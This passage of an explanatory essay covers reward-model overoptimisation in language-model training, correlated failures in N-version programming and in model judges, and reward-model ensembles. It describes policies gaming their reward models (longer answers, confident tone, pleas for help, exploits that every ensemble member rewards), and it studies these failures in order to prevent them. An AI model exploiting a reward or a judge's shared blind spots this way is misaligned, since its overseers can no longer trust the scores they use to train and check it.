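They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score. In both cases, it rose and then fell. They fitted a simple formula to each curve, with d standing for the square root of the KL distance and the starting policy's average reward set to zero:

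gold reward with best-of-n = d(a − b·d)

gold reward with reinforcement learning = d(a − b·log d)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on factors such as the reward model's size and the amount of data. Roughly, a describes how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and b how strongly that improvement fades and then reverses.

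Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1 and b = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula. The KL distance of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the number of answers, n, determines d.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL distance | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
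| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), which is 2 here, and returns to zero at twice that distance. The first sixteen answers provide 90% of the possible gain. After the peak, the gold reward falls slowly as n grows, because each further step in d requires many times more answers. It would take about 24 million answers per request for the gold reward to fall back to its level with one answer.

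With reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Reinforcement learning reaches larger distances than best-of-n because each update builds on the last. Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that their formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

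The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. They then ran an experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well. They couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score.

### What changes the curve

Larger reward models held up better under optimisation. With reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same a for every size of reward model, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The early improvement was therefore about the same across sizes, but with larger models it lasted longer and reached a higher peak.

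Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no sign that a larger policy finds a reward model's weaknesses sooner. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. They compared only two sizes, and neither policy was capable enough to manipulate the reward model strategically. They warned that their laws might break down for policies that can.

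The two optimisation methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy score instead of KL distance. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger increase in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward eventually peaked higher.

### How far to trust the gold model

The curves are averages over many requests, and individual requests can behave differently. One request was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given ten answers to choose from, a small proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Given a hundred, the proxy picked a description of a tornado. The proxy scored this much higher than the sponge, but the gold model scored it at −0.34. Given 30,000, the proxy picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55.

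So even the gold model gave the pothole a higher score than the sponge, which is the usual solution to the riddle. The gold score is more trustworthy than the proxy only by definition, because the gold model produced the comparisons used to train the proxy. The experiment can't detect errors that the two models share, and such errors seem likely, since both are versions of GPT-3 with an added output for the score. It also can't detect cases like the robot hand, where people prefer an output that merely looks good. Overoptimisation against real human judgments could therefore be worse than these curves suggest, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton list both problems as limitations.

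### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, a higher score still means a better answer on average if the gold reward and the noise are independent and follow bell curves. If both also average zero, the average gold reward among answers with a proxy score of c is

c × (variance of the gold reward) / (variance of the gold reward + variance of the noise).

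If the gold reward has a variance of 3 and the noise a variance of 1, each additional point on the proxy brings three quarters of a point of gold reward on average, so the gold reward keeps rising with the proxy. If the noise has heavy tails, meaning it occasionally produces enormous errors, the gold reward may not keep rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant. For example, a reward model may learn to favor longer answers because they are usually better in the comparisons, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. On this interpretation, b measures how badly the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers, which would explain why b was smaller for larger reward models.

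Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the true reward can rise and then fall even when the proxy doesn't become less accurate on unfamiliar behaviour. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action, so every reward function has a fixed direction in which the total increases fastest. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides, because no frequency can be negative and the environment limits which situations a policy can reach.

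We can imagine someone walking across a walled field where the proxy increases towards the east and the true reward increases in a direction 60 degrees north of east. The walker heads east, and every metre raises the true reward by half a unit. Then a wall running south-east blocks the way. Following the wall still takes the walker 0.71 metres east for every metre walked, so the proxy continues to rise. But this path is 105 degrees away from the direction of the true reward, so the true reward falls by 0.26 units per metre. The angle between the proxy and the true reward was 60 degrees throughout, and the true reward fell only because the wall stopped the walker from going straight east.

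Karwowski and colleagues also prove that an optimiser that always takes the steepest available path turns steadily away from the proxy's direction. The risk that the true reward will fall therefore grows as optimisation continues, and it is higher when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger.

### When to stop

This geometry leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the designer doesn't know the true reward but knows that its direction is within 60 degrees of the proxy's. Any step within 30 degrees of the proxy's direction is at most 90 degrees from the true one, so it can't lower the true reward. The walker should stop once the path turns more than 30 degrees away from east, which happens here at the wall. More generally, if the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, optimisation should stop once its path turns more than 90 − θ degrees away from the proxy's direction. The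 path never turns back, so waiting won't lead to a better direction.

The rule protects against the worst case but can prevent improvement in others. If the true reward had increased in the direction 60 degrees south of east, following the wall would have raised it by almost a full unit per metre, and the rule would have stopped the walker just before the fastest improvement.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often such falls occur in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 situations. They paired true rewards with proxies at varying distances and increased the optimisation pressure in steps. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their 30,400 trials. This rate depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models. The stopping rule is also hard to apply to language models, because a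 designer would need a limit on how wrong the reward model is and a way to calculate directions over enormously many possible texts.

### Length and other exploited features

Of the features that training exploits, length is the easiest to measure. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether their larger reward model preferred the edited versions. When the edit made a summary longer, the reward model and a separate group of people each preferred the edited version about 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 66% of the time (63% in the paper's main text). The reward model therefore undervalued improvements that made a summary shorter.

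The trained policies wrote longer summaries. Length accounted for about a third of the larger policy's advantage over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries. A statistical correction for length lowered the rate at which labellers preferred the larger policy's summaries to human-written ones by roughly five percentage points, to about 65%. Some of the additional length was probably useful, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. A penalty on length therefore also discourages details that readers want.

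In another test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about 66% of the time, and the larger one about 25%. The heavily optimised policy that produced pleas for help had trained against an earlier reward model of the smaller size, so it may have been exploiting the same weakness.

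A confident tone is another commonly cited exploit. It's harder to measure than length because researchers can count words automatically, but they need a judge to decide whether an answer sounds more confident than its content justifies.

Correcting for one exploited feature doesn't necessarily stop overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The researchers used GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for the gold reward. They found that overoptimisation still occurred, and that quality followed the same formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted for reinforcement learning. They also tried penalising length. This changed the policy's quality at a given KL distance, but quality still declined with further optimisation, and the penalty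 might have made the decline worse. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

### Remedies for a single reward model

The most common remedy is the KL penalty. In the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, it worked much like stopping training early. At the same KL distance, a policy trained with the penalty had the same gold reward as one trained without it, but a higher proxy score. The penalty therefore limited the damage without making the reward model harder to exploit. The researchers noted that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

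Collecting new comparisons during training addresses the cause more directly, because the reward model then learns from the kinds of answers that the policy currently writes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimated the benefit from their formula. If developers divide training into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final gold reward increases by

b × d × log k.

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, training to d = 8 in a single round would give a gold reward of about 3.8, and splitting the training into four equal rounds would give about 6.6. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances in d add up, which the researchers did not test. Adding more rounds must stop helping at some point, since the formula fails for very short rounds. New comparisons also can't correct for evaluators who prefer the wrong answer, as with the robot hand.

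Newer reward models differ mainly in what they produce. Wu's 2025 survey, *Sailing by the Stars*, distinguishes models that give only a score, models that write a critique, and models that do both. Critiques have become more popular because they can draw on the reasoning abilities of recent language models and give more detailed feedback. Developers can also read them to see why an answer did well, but some training algorithms can't use a written critique without first converting it. Other models score each step of an answer's reasoning instead of only the result. Wu still lists overfitting and reward hacking among the weaknesses of trained reward models in general. Another option is to average several reward models, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017.

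*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to find what a policy has learned to exploit and then remove it. The method compares a model before and after training with feedback, and doesn't need access to the original reward model. It collects one answer from the trained version and several from the original version to the same request. A new reward model then learns to pick out the trained version's answer. Its scores estimate what the training rewarded, although several different reward functions could explain the same change in behaviour.

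The next step splits each score into contributions from many features, only a few of which are active in any one answer. The researchers then examine a small set of answers known to exploit the reward. They flag a feature if it raises the score on those answers and its contribution is more than two standard deviations above its usual average. Developers can then retrain the model with a reward that ignores the flagged features, penalises them or limits their total contribution. They can also train the model to imitate its own answers that scored well with those features excluded.

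Beigi and colleagues tested the method on overoptimisation against a synthetic gold reward, on overly long answers and on excessive refusals. Their reconstructed rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or higher, and more than 90% of the answers the method flagged as exploiting the reward did so. The corrected models exploited the reward significantly less and stayed within 3% of the original model's capabilities.

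These results are promising, but they concern exploits that researchers had already recognised, because the method needs examples of an exploit to identify its features. The features of an unnoticed exploit will probably remain in the part of the reward that the method treats as legitimate, and retraining will continue to reinforce them.

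## Independently written programs that failed on the same inputs

The schedulers took their evidence from users' own programs, and most of the policies in the last section trained against a single reward model. Builders of safety-critical software have long tried comparing answers from several separate sources instead. In N-version programming, an idea from the late 1970s, separate teams each write their own version of a program from the same specification. A computer runs all N versions on every input and, if their outputs differ, usually adopts the majority's answer.

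N-version programming depends on the same assumption as a conjunctive rule, that checks built separately will fail on different inputs. The programs' mistakes aren't exploits, because no optimiser searches for weaknesses in them. Swedish State Railways used N-version programming in conjunctive form. Two programs controlled points and signals around Gothenburg, and if their results differed, the signals turned red. A wrong green light therefore required both programs to make the same mistake.

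Since independent failures would rarely coincide, some engineers concluded that each version could be less reliable than a program used alone would have to be. Someone suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

The idea of redundancy came from hardware, where parts wear out at different times. Even there, a single cause can make all the redundant parts fail together, which is called a common-mode failure. One aircraft crashed because a vibration affected all three parts of a system that engineers had triplicated for safety. Programs don't wear out, so all their failures come from mistakes in design, and people working separately can make the same mistake.

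### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested the assumption by having 27 students write the same program, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. It evaluated fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the results to make the decision.

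The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each student received fifteen examples with correct outputs, and each finished program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Every program got a different set of tests, because a common set might have filtered out mistakes the programs shared.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs, which they estimated was equivalent to about twenty years of use if an unusual event occurred every ten minutes. For each input, a program produced 241 yes-or-no results. They counted a failure if the program crashed or if any result differed from that of a trusted "gold program". Like the gold reward model in the last section, the gold program couldn't reveal mistakes that it shared with the programs it was checking, but any such mistakes would have been further evidence against independence.

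The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1% of the total.

To test independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how often failures should coincide by chance. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

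They similarly calculated P₁, the probability that exactly one version fails. The probability that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. Multiplying this by a million gives about 127 expected inputs with multiple failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on a software-engineering blog. The standard deviation is about 11, so the actual number, 1,255, was about a hundred standard deviations too high.

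Exactly two versions failed on 551 of those inputs, three failed on 343, and eight failed on two inputs. Versions from different universities also failed together. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and a version from Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine version failed 936 times in total, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

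### Shared mistakes and different mistakes

Some versions failed on the same inputs because the students had misunderstood the problem in the same way. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle formed at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these values. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed whenever the second did.

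Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but a computer's rounding can make the result wrong. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their versions, but these failures rarely coincided. More than one version failed because of it on only eight inputs.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so people go wrong in the same places. They also suggested that compilers and tests tend to catch the mistakes that only one person makes and miss the shared ones. If so, testing makes each version more reliable but increases the proportion of the remaining mistakes that are shared.

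Programs can also fail on the same inputs when their mistakes are different. In a later paper, Knight and Leveson reported that many faults behind the coincident failures looked unrelated, and that some were in entirely different parts of the programs. So a designer who inspects two checks and finds no common flaw can't conclude that they will fail on different inputs.

### The dispute over the experiment

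Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected to the experiment, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) quotes their objections at length and answers them.

They mainly objected that the students had not followed N-version programming as UCLA practised it. Avizienis called their work a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a rigorous one would have eliminated most of the faults before the programs were accepted. He and Lyu also pointed out that the problem was small, with a six-page specification, while the specification in their own six-version study was 64 pages long. In that study, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

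Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA study had counted identical faults but had not tested the important question of whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. Their own programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although they conceded that the inputs in that experiment may have been deliberately difficult. They also argued that the long UCLA specification made the versions more alike by prescribing algorithms and intermediate results.

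Joseph objected to the definition of failure. He argued that an N-version system produces a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors, because different wrong answers reveal that something has gone wrong. Knight and Leveson answered that a system which must keep running also fails if it produces no answer. Their reply suits an aircraft, but Joseph's definition is better for a railway signal that can turn red, or a reward that a developer can withhold. In this experiment, the choice of definition apparently made no difference. The researchers got the same outcome when they repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results, where any two wrong versions necessarily give the same wrong answer.

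The strongest reply was a replication led by NASA, in which four universities produced 20 versions of a different program using methods close to UCLA's. The group that analysed the versions, which included Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. The critics were right that both experiments used students and fairly small programs, but they had no data showing that a better process makes failures independent.

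Majority voting among three of Knight and Leveson's versions reduced the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%, and they never claimed that using several versions was useless. However, if the versions had failed independently, voting would have reduced the rate to about 0.0001%, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk roughly fortyfold.

### Why difficult inputs make failures coincide

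*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown that programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never influence each other. The argument requires only that some inputs are harder than others.

Let q(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Suppose someone picks two versions at random, without regard to each other. For any particular x, the chance that both fail is q(x) × q(x). Averaging over all inputs, and writing E for the average, gives

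chance that both fail = E[q²] = (E[q])² + variance of q.

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be only the first term, the square of the average failure rate. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally hard. Otherwise, two versions fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, half of all versions fail on each hard input, and no version fails on the rest. The average failure rate is then 0.5%. If failures were independent, two randomly chosen versions would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs. Instead, they both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs and a hundred times as many. If one version fails, the input must be hard, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 0.5% to 50%.

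The gap grows with the number of versions. In this example, three versions fail together on 0.125% of inputs, 10,000 times the rate that independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this for majority voting, using a distribution of difficulty that they thought reasonable and versions that each failed on about 0.02% of inputs. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but their model required seventeen.

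Majority voting can become less reliable as the number of versions increases. If 60% of all versions fail on an input, a larger group is more likely to contain a wrong majority. Requiring every version to agree avoids this, because adding a version can never make it more likely that all of them fail. But if every version fails on some inputs, adding more won't help with those inputs.

The same argument applies to checks on the outputs of a language model. Let x be a bad output and q(x) the chance that a randomly chosen check wrongly passes it. If q(x) is higher for some bad outputs than for others, which seems almost certain, two such checks will both wrongly pass a bad output more often than they would if their errors were independent.

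Optimisation pressure makes this worse. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive with fixed frequencies, but training shifts a policy's outputs towards whatever earns the reward. If training made all the bad outputs in the example like the deceptive 1%, 25% of them would pass both checks, up from 0.25%, without any change to the checks.

### Versions written by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods. Suppose method A produces versions that fail on input x with probability q_A(x), and method B produces versions that fail with probability q_B(x). For one version of each kind,

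chance that both fail = E[q_A] × E[q_B] + covariance of q_A and q_B.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. It can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. If it is negative, because each method tends to do well on inputs that are hard for the other, two versions written with different methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

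Suppose again that each method has trouble with 1% of inputs, and that half of its versions fail on each of those inputs. If the two methods have trouble with the same inputs, two versions, one from each method, both fail on 0.25% of all inputs, as before. If the methods share a tenth of their difficult inputs, the figure falls to 0.025%, which is still ten times the rate expected if the failures were independent. If they share none, the two versions never fail together.

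This is the best theoretical case for requiring several conditions. It also changes the designer's task from having different people build the checks to finding checks with different weaknesses, and it is hard to confirm in advance that the weaknesses differ. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) concluded in *Modelling software design diversity* that using diverse versions clearly improves reliability, but that the size of the improvement is disputed and hard to assess for any particular system. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't settle the question either if the required failure rate is extremely low, because the failures are too rare to observe.

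### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Coding agents have made it cheap to write dozens of versions of a program. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it write, run and correct programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to agents based on 23 models and asked each for one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 tests. The researchers then ran these 48 on a million random inputs.

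| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per version | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs expected to defeat two or more versions | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs that did | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' failures also coincided far more often than expected by chance, at 29 standard deviations above the expected number. About three quarters of the 115 expected coincidences come from the one version with 10,469 failures, which makes the excess look smaller than in 1986. Among the Rust versions alone, the researchers found 419 coincidences, compared with about 5 expected if failures were independent.

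Most of the versions that failed made the same mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions require finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. If two points are ten units apart and the third lies one unit to the side of their midpoint, a circle of radius 5 contains them all, but the circle through them has a radius of 13. If the radius limit were 6, these versions would wrongly report that the points don't fit.

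Using different languages and agents did little to prevent versions from failing on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues' counts of matching pairs imply that sixteen of the 21 versions with any failures failed on exactly the same inputs, including versions in all three languages. However, none of the versions written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, failed at all. Some combinations would therefore have worked very well, but nobody could have identified them from the 200 tests, because all 48 versions had passed.

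Ron and colleagues still recommend using several versions. Majority voting among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of possible groups of three never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. Much of the improvement came from outvoting the worst version, which alone added 218 to the single-version average. The other 47 versions averaged about 173 failures, so voting improved less on a typical version. Voting removed mistakes that only one version made, but not the mistake that sixteen versions shared.

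### Language models that choose the same wrong answers

The interceptor program is only one task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured, across thousands of multiple-choice questions, how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. This is Joseph's stricter kind of coincidence, which comparing the two answers can't detect.

Across 349 models on one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 71 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after accounting for company and architecture.

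Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of this result. If the key is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the right answer, and the leaderboard will count all of them as wrong. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, which is another form of the varying difficulty Eckhardt and Lee described.

Shared mistakes matter particularly when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each of several companies as a judge, and counted another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. The overestimate was largest for models from the judge's own company.

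Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether the problem extends to models from different companies. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so they measured agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

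Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they will both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so they should agree on about 65% of questions. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is about 0.28, on a scale where 0 means they agree only as often as independent models would and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

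They then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. The correlation averaged 0.84. It weakened when the researchers controlled for accuracy, but remained significant for every judge. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

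This evidence is correlational, and Goel and colleagues note that establishing a cause would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable. Still, a developer who requires several model judges to approve an output should expect them to wrongly approve many of the same outputs, even if different companies built the judges. Adding better judges may not help as much as their accuracy suggests. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers.

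## Several reward models required to agree

Each reward model in an ensemble scores every answer, and the ensemble combines the scores into one reward. As in N-version programming, the hope is that an answer that exploits one model's mistake won't get an undeserved high score from the others. But these models usually have much more in common than programs written by different teams. Developers often start them all from the same language model and train them on the same human comparisons, so only randomness in training makes them differ.

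### Agreement before optimisation, disagreement after

Chance can make a large difference to what a reward model learns, because several features of good answers tend to occur together in the comparisons. Suppose the preferred answers are usually both accurate and polite. One reward model may rely mostly on accuracy and another mostly on politeness, and both will predict people's choices well. They disagree only about answers that are accurate but rude, or polite but wrong, and the comparisons contain few of these. Training a policy against the second model will produce many polite, wrong answers. Researchers call this underspecification, because the training data don't determine how a model treats unfamiliar inputs.

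Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this effect at Google in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained the same kind of language model five times, each with a different random seed, a number that set the model's initial parameters and which texts it learned from. They then turned each model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 reward models for every task and model size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest models were right 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

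The researchers then used individual reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries. By the picking model's own scores, unselected summaries averaged 0.67 and selected ones averaged 2.88. The selected summaries averaged 2.63 when scored by reward models with the same pretraining as the picking model, and 2.35 when scored by models with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared under the differently pretrained models. Two models with different pretraining picked the same summary 26% of the time, compared with 43% for models with the same pretraining. Larger models didn't close the gap, and reinforcement learning made the models' rankings diverge further.

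If the reward models in an ensemble give similar scores to ordinary answers but different scores to an answer that exploits one of them, their disagreement can serve as a warning and be used to lower that answer's reward.

### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining scores:

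mean reward = average of the scores

worst-case reward = lowest of the scores

variance-penalised reward = average of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. Training against the lowest score, called worst-case optimisation, comes closest of the three to a conjunctive rule.

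The following example has three reward models and uses λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 2.0, 1.8, 2.1 | 1.97 | 1.8 | 1.96 |
| Exploit of one model | 6.0, 0.5, 0.4 | 2.30 | 0.4 | −1.12 |
| Exploit of all three models | 4.0, 3.8, 4.1 | 3.97 | 3.8 | 3.96 |
| Better answer that one model undervalues | 3.5, 3.4, 1.2 | 2.70 | 1.2 | 2.14 |

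The mean ranks both exploits above the honest answer. When an exploit fools only one model, that model's extreme score outweighs the poor scores from the other two. The minimum and the variance penalty both reject this exploit, and any λ above about 0.05 would have been enough for the penalty to do so, but neither method rejects the exploit that fools all three models.

The minimum also ranks the better answer in the last row below the honest one, because a single model's mistakenly low score can determine the reward. The variance penalty avoids this mistake here, but would make it with a larger λ. Unlike the minimum, the variance penalty requires the developer to choose a value for λ.

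In the table, each model scores the shared exploit exactly two points higher than the honest answer, so the spread between models is the same for both and doesn't reveal the exploit. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this problem is general. If an answer were two points worse and every model overrated it by two more points, all its scores would stay the same. Scores of 4.0, 3.8 and 4.1 could therefore belong to an excellent answer or to an exploit, and no formula that uses only the scores can distinguish the two.

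Taking the minimum also requires the models to share a zero point. Training on comparisons doesn't give them one, because it fixes only the differences between scores. If one model's scores were all five points lower than the others', its score would always be the minimum and the other models would have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty in training that pulled the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

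### Ensembles trained on simulated preferences

Coste and colleagues used the set-up of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large gold reward model replaces human judges. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and most of the proxy reward models had 44 million. Each ensemble contained five reward models that started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in the order of the data and the initial state of the output layer that produces the score. Because human labellers often disagree, the researchers also ran the experiments with 25% of the gold model's choices reversed.

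The first experiments used best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per request. Without reversed labels, all three ways of combining scores improved the final gold reward by about 30% over the average for single reward models. With a quarter of the labels reversed, the improvement was up to about 75% (70% in the paper's abstract). The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation in either case, but the mean did when labels were reversed.

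The 75% refers to average gold scores and can exaggerate how different the answers were. With reversed labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's pick higher than a single reward model's pick about 58% of the time. This figure was almost the same for the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty.

In reinforcement learning, which was a harder test, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but the gold reward still declined eventually unless the researchers also penalised KL distance. A very small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented the decline without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the researchers needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy ended up with a much lower gold reward.

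The two safeguards probably complement each other because they discourage different things. A KL penalty penalizes every departure from the starting model, including improvements. A variance penalty applies only where the reward models disagree, so the policy can still move towards answers that they all rate highly. The KL penalty can then be small, because it only has to limit the gaming that the variance penalty doesn't prevent. When Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps with this combination, the gold reward remained stable.

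With reversed labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy trained against their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that a policy trained against the mean moves towards answers that some of the models overrate.

Testing the reward models on held-out comparisons would not have identified which were safe to use alone. The least accurate model did not lead to overoptimisation, while some more accurate ones did. Ensembles of four models worked about as well as ensembles of five, and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

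### Different fine-tuning or different pretraining

All of these ensembles started from a single pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues compared such ensembles with more diverse ones, whose five members were each pretrained separately. They tested both kinds on summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without contradicting them. The first two tasks used human comparisons. A larger reward model, trained on the same data as the ensembles, evaluated the results.

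Both kinds of ensemble did better than a single reward model, and the kind with different pretraining did best. When a single reward model selected the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the larger model preferred the selected summary to one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90.0% for one with different pretraining, both using the mean. With best-of-32 selection on the assistant task, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%, in the same order.

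The difference was much greater in reinforcement learning with small reward models. The table gives the larger model's average score on the assistant task for policies trained against reward models with 220 million parameters. The ensembles again used the mean.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Single reward model | Ensemble with shared pretraining | Ensemble with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
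| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong KL penalty, the choice of reward makes little difference because the policy can't move far enough to exploit it. As the penalty weakens, the score collapses first for the single model and then for the ensemble with shared pretraining. The score for the ensemble with different pretraining improves when the penalty is weakened somewhat, but it also falls in the last row. Diverse pretraining therefore delayed overoptimisation here and made it milder, but didn't prevent it.

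Eisenstein and colleagues also tried combining the reward models' scores by taking the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The choice of method mattered less than how the reward models differed from one another. The mean was usually the best method or close to it. They found the minimum worse overall, though it did slightly better than the mean with the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries.

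### Exploits that every member rewarded

The researchers then looked at what the policies had learned to write. They identified five changes that ensembles with different pretraining did not prevent.

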